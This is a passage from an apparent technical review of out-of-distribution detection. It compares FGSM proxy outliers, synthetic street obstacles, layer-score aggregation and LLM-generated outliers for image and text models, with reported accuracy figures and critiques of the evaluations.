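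Each test set comes from only 21 patients. The reported rates are not multiples of 1/21, so the test presumably used several slices per patient. Slices of the same brain resemble one another. If each patient counted once, an AUROC of 90% would have a standard error of about five percentage points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the large gains over softmax, but it could explain the lead over pixel density for T2-weighted scans with the Caltech network. The false-alarm threshold is also uncertain, since 5% of 21 patients is about one person.

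None of the five competing methods combines scores from the U-Net's layers, so the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit comes from the weights learned from proxies and how much from the channel densities. A version with equal weights on the same densities would have been a useful comparison.

### Does FGSM resemble a change of scanner?

FGSM and a change of scanner both alter pixel values without introducing new objects, so FGSM proxies may be better suited to brain scans than to house numbers. But FGSM changes every pixel by the same small amount, whereas a different scanner can change the brightness, sharpness and noise of the whole image, and T2 weighting reverses the contrast between fluid and tissue.

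Erdil and colleagues did not repeat their channel-by-channel comparison of FGSM images and real outliers for the U-Nets, so the good AUROCs are only indirect evidence that FGSM imitates the changes that real outliers cause in these networks.

It is also unclear how often flagging a scan would prevent a bad segmentation. With the HCP network, the detector separated Caltech's T1-weighted scans from in-distribution scans slightly better than it separated T2-weighted ones. But a network may still segment T1-weighted scans from another site well, and flagging them would then create unnecessary work.

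### FGSM proxies for object detection

An object-detection network draws a box around each object and labels it, so the outlier detector has to evaluate each box separately. Wilson and colleagues predict the boxes on the clean image, then use them to extract features from both that image and its FGSM-perturbed copy. Each pair of feature vectors therefore describes the same object, even if the perturbation would have moved or removed its box.

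Wilson and colleagues' method did well on a network trained on street scenes from Berkeley DeepDrive. With a ResNet-50, it caught 84.0% of unfamiliar objects in OpenImages and 67.4% in MS-COCO, compared with 64.5% and 55.7% for VOS, which retrains the network with synthetic feature vectors. Any FGSM step between 1 and 20 gave better results than VOS on this network. The best step may still depend on the architecture, since they used 8 for ResNet-50 and 1 for RegNetX.

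This approach can only be applied to objects that the object-detection network has already drawn a box around. These networks learn to treat unlabelled objects as background, so they may draw no box around an unfamiliar obstacle in the road.

### Synthetic obstacles in street scenes

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, trained the network itself to find such obstacles. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and got 90 kinds, including penguins, sofas and loose tyres. They then used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to add these objects to real street scenes, either on empty road or in place of a car or other familiar object.

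The generator doesn't always follow its prompt. Ilyas and colleagues therefore checked each result with Grounding DINO, a vision-language model that finds objects from a text description:

1. If it found the requested object, they replaced the original box with a tighter one.
2. If the generator had painted another car where a car had been, they restored the original image and label.
3. If it found nothing, they deleted the box.

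Object-detection networks were fine-tuned on 10,702 images containing 82,197 familiar objects and 15,604 synthetic outliers. All the outliers shared one extra class.

The tests used photographs of real obstacles. The table gives average precision, which is high when a detector finds most of the objects with few false detections. The score is averaged over ten thresholds for how closely a predicted box must match the correct one.

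| Method | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGainS, an earlier method | 8.1% | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| Grounding DINO without fine-tuning | 48.5% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| DINO-DETR (ResNet-50), fine-tuned | 48.8% | 26.9% | 35.3% |
| DINO-DETR (Swin-L), fine-tuned | 57.6% | 25.7% | 35.9% |
| Grounding DINO, fine-tuned | 55.6% | 29.4% | 39.2% |

Training with synthetic obstacles improved Grounding DINO on all three sets, although the model could already find many obstacles from prompts alone. The training also let DINO-DETR, which otherwise detects only a fixed list of classes, find unfamiliar objects.

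On RoadObstacle, the fine-tuned ResNet-50 network found 85.2% of the obstacles, while VOS found 2.9%. This gap shows why the boxes matter. VOS learns from synthetic feature vectors how to classify a box, but not where to draw one. However, about half of the fine-tuned network's outlier detections there were false.

Adding outlier detection reduced accuracy on familiar objects. With the ResNet-50 network, average precision on the familiar classes fell from 40.8% to 38.8%. The drop was largest for bicycles and trailers, which were rare and had lost many training examples to the inserted obstacles.

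### What made the synthetic obstacles useful

Replacing the original, loose boxes with tighter ones helped most. It raised average precision from 1.3% to 46.9% on RoadObstacle and from 1.9% to 29.3% on LostAndFound, a dataset of small road hazards. Correcting the labels helped with familiar objects. Of the 9,952 cars that the generator was supposed to replace with something else, 1,307 were still cars afterward, and restoring their car labels raised average precision for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%.

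Missing labels were also harmful, because a network trained on unlabelled outliers learns to treat unfamiliar objects as background. When Ilyas and colleagues left 2,741 synthetic outliers in the images without labels, average precision on RoadAnomaly fell from 26.0% to 20.0%. Removing the same outliers lowered it only to 25.8%.

The number of outliers mattered less. Using a quarter of the altered images gave 46.4% on RoadObstacle, compared with 48.7% for the full set and 12.0% with no synthetic outliers. It also barely reduced accuracy on familiar objects.

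The synthetic outliers did not have to match the real ones closely. Twenty of the 90 kinds of synthetic outlier also appeared in the test sets, but removing them lowered the ResNet-50 network's results by at most 1.5 percentage points. For Grounding DINO on LostAndFound, removing them lowered average precision from 29.2% to 25.6%, while removing 20 kinds that did not appear in the tests lowered it to 25.1%, which suggests that the variety of outliers mattered more than their overlap with the test sets.

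The results may be somewhat too high, because Ilyas and colleagues compared training set-ups on the same real obstacles they used for testing. The length of training matters in particular. Between the first and fourth passes through the data, average precision on LostAndFound fell from 36.1% to 27.5%, while precision on familiar objects kept rising. Someone without real obstacles to test on would have no direct way to tell when to stop training.

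### Why gradient steps do not suit text

A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector called an embedding. FGSM can move this vector because the loss has a gradient with respect to it, but the new vector usually doesn't match any token's embedding. Suppose the embedding of "good" is (0.4, 0.1) and a step of 0.1 moves it to (0.5, 0.0). If "good" is still the nearest word, converting the vector back to text gives "good" again. A larger step might reach another word, but that can change the sentence's meaning.

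*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) notes that perturbation methods from computer vision do not suit text because it is discrete. A developer could still pass altered embeddings to the network, but no text a user could type would produce them. Text detectors usually rely on in-distribution text alone, use outliers from other sources, or use outliers written by a language model.

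### Combining layers without outliers

The same 2023 study combines layer scores in text classifiers without using any outliers. It computes a list of scores for each training text, one per layer, and an anomaly detector learns which lists are normal for each class. One such detector, the isolation forest, splits the data at random and treats a point as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest. Unlike a fixed weighted sum, an anomaly detector can detect an unusual combination of scores even if each score is ordinary.

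The tests covered about 180 pairs of datasets in four languages, with up to 150 classes. The table gives the mean AUROC, and its last column shows the best of five anomaly detectors, including the isolation forest. Data depth measures how central a text is among the training texts.

| Score at each layer | Last layer only | Mean of all layers | Isolation forest | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
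| Mahalanobis distance | 92% | 74% | 94% | 94% |
| Cosine similarity | 92% | 93% | 94% | 99% |
| Data depth | 66% | 84% | 89% | 89% |

The last layer was rarely the best single layer, which matches the results for images. But averaging the layers made the Mahalanobis score much worse. The isolation forest improved all three scores, so it seems the safest choice when no outliers are available. The 99% result is less certain to carry over, because it comes from the best of many combinations compared on the test outliers.

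### Averaging over words

Text detectors often average the embeddings of all tokens, much as image detectors average a channel over all positions. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this averaging hides outliers completely. Each in-distribution text has two tokens, with embeddings near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while each outlier has tokens with embeddings near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text have an average embedding close to (0, 0).

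Their remedy is a weighted average. If the columns of $Z$ are the token embeddings and $w$ is a learned vector, the text is summarised by

$$\bar z = Z\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta Z^{\top}w)$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the average favours tokens that match $w$. With $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$, the in-distribution tokens get weights of 0.98 and 0.02, and their average is about (0.96, 0.96). The outlier's tokens get equal weights and still average (0, 0), so the two texts are now easy to separate. The detector learns several such vectors from in-distribution text and adds up the squared distances.

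Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on a model that summarises BBC articles. The outliers were other news articles, Reddit posts and chat dialogues. The mean detection rate was 95.3%, compared with 60.3% for the Mahalanobis distance between ordinary averages. English-to-French translation was much harder, and the best version detected only 29.6% of outliers, which included legal, medical and religious texts.

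The detector can also learn from proxy outliers. For summarisation, Hofmann and colleagues used up to 10,000 texts from a large web collection as proxies, and the AUROC rose as they added more. They warn that the detector's boundary may be in the wrong place if real outliers differ from the proxies.

### Outliers written by a language model

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 to write the outliers. One of their experiments resembles the image detectors that weight fixed scores. It used a reward model, which rates chatbot answers by how much people would like them. The model ranked answers correctly for 98% of ordinary chat examples but only 58% of reasoning examples, so its ratings for code and mathematics needed a warning.

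A single linear layer was trained on the last-layer activations of the unchanged reward model to separate chat from generated outliers. It classified 94.8% of real test examples correctly, compared with 95.2% when it was trained on real code and mathematics.

In other experiments, Llama 2 was fine-tuned to classify text and recognise outliers at the same time. The table shows detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate for outliers that resemble the training text. The third column gives the best result from four scores that use no outliers.

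| Training text | Outliers | No outliers | Generated outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | Film reviews | 38.1% | 89.8% | 99.9% |
| Online comments | Statements about minorities | 16.2% | 87.3% | 95.2% |
| Unethical requests | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 10.3% | 44.2% | 78.0% |
| Unethical requests | Discrimination and hate speech | 8.3% | 33.6% | 49.4% |

Generated outliers helped in every case, but the task was easier than detecting unforeseen outliers because Abbas and colleagues apparently generated separate training text for each kind of test outlier. In a stricter test, a detector trained on generated statements about minorities and generated mathematics problems caught all the Python programming problems, although its training data included no proxies for them. However, programming problems look very different from online comments, so this result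 is only weak evidence that the method can detect unforeseen near outliers.

### What is in-distribution for a large language model?

General-purpose language models learn from so much text that it is hard to say what lies outside their training distribution, and *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary as blurry. Hofmann and colleagues add that the training data are often secret and that models are trained in several phases, each with different data. Even with access to the data, estimating the statistics many detectors need would be impractical, according to *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026).

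A builder can avoid this problem by defining the distribution according to the application. For a banking assistant, ordinary banking questions would be in-distribution and requests for poems would be outliers, even though the underlying model has seen many poems. The detector then needs only a sample of banking questions, not the model's original training data. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* follows this approach without using outliers. It fits a small additional model to how activations change from layer to layer.

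Access to the activations can still be an obstacle. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) points out that many models do not expose their hidden layers, and that calculating scores from exposed layers can be computationally demanding. Someone who uses a model through a text-only interface cannot calculate layer or channel scores, whatever proxies they have.
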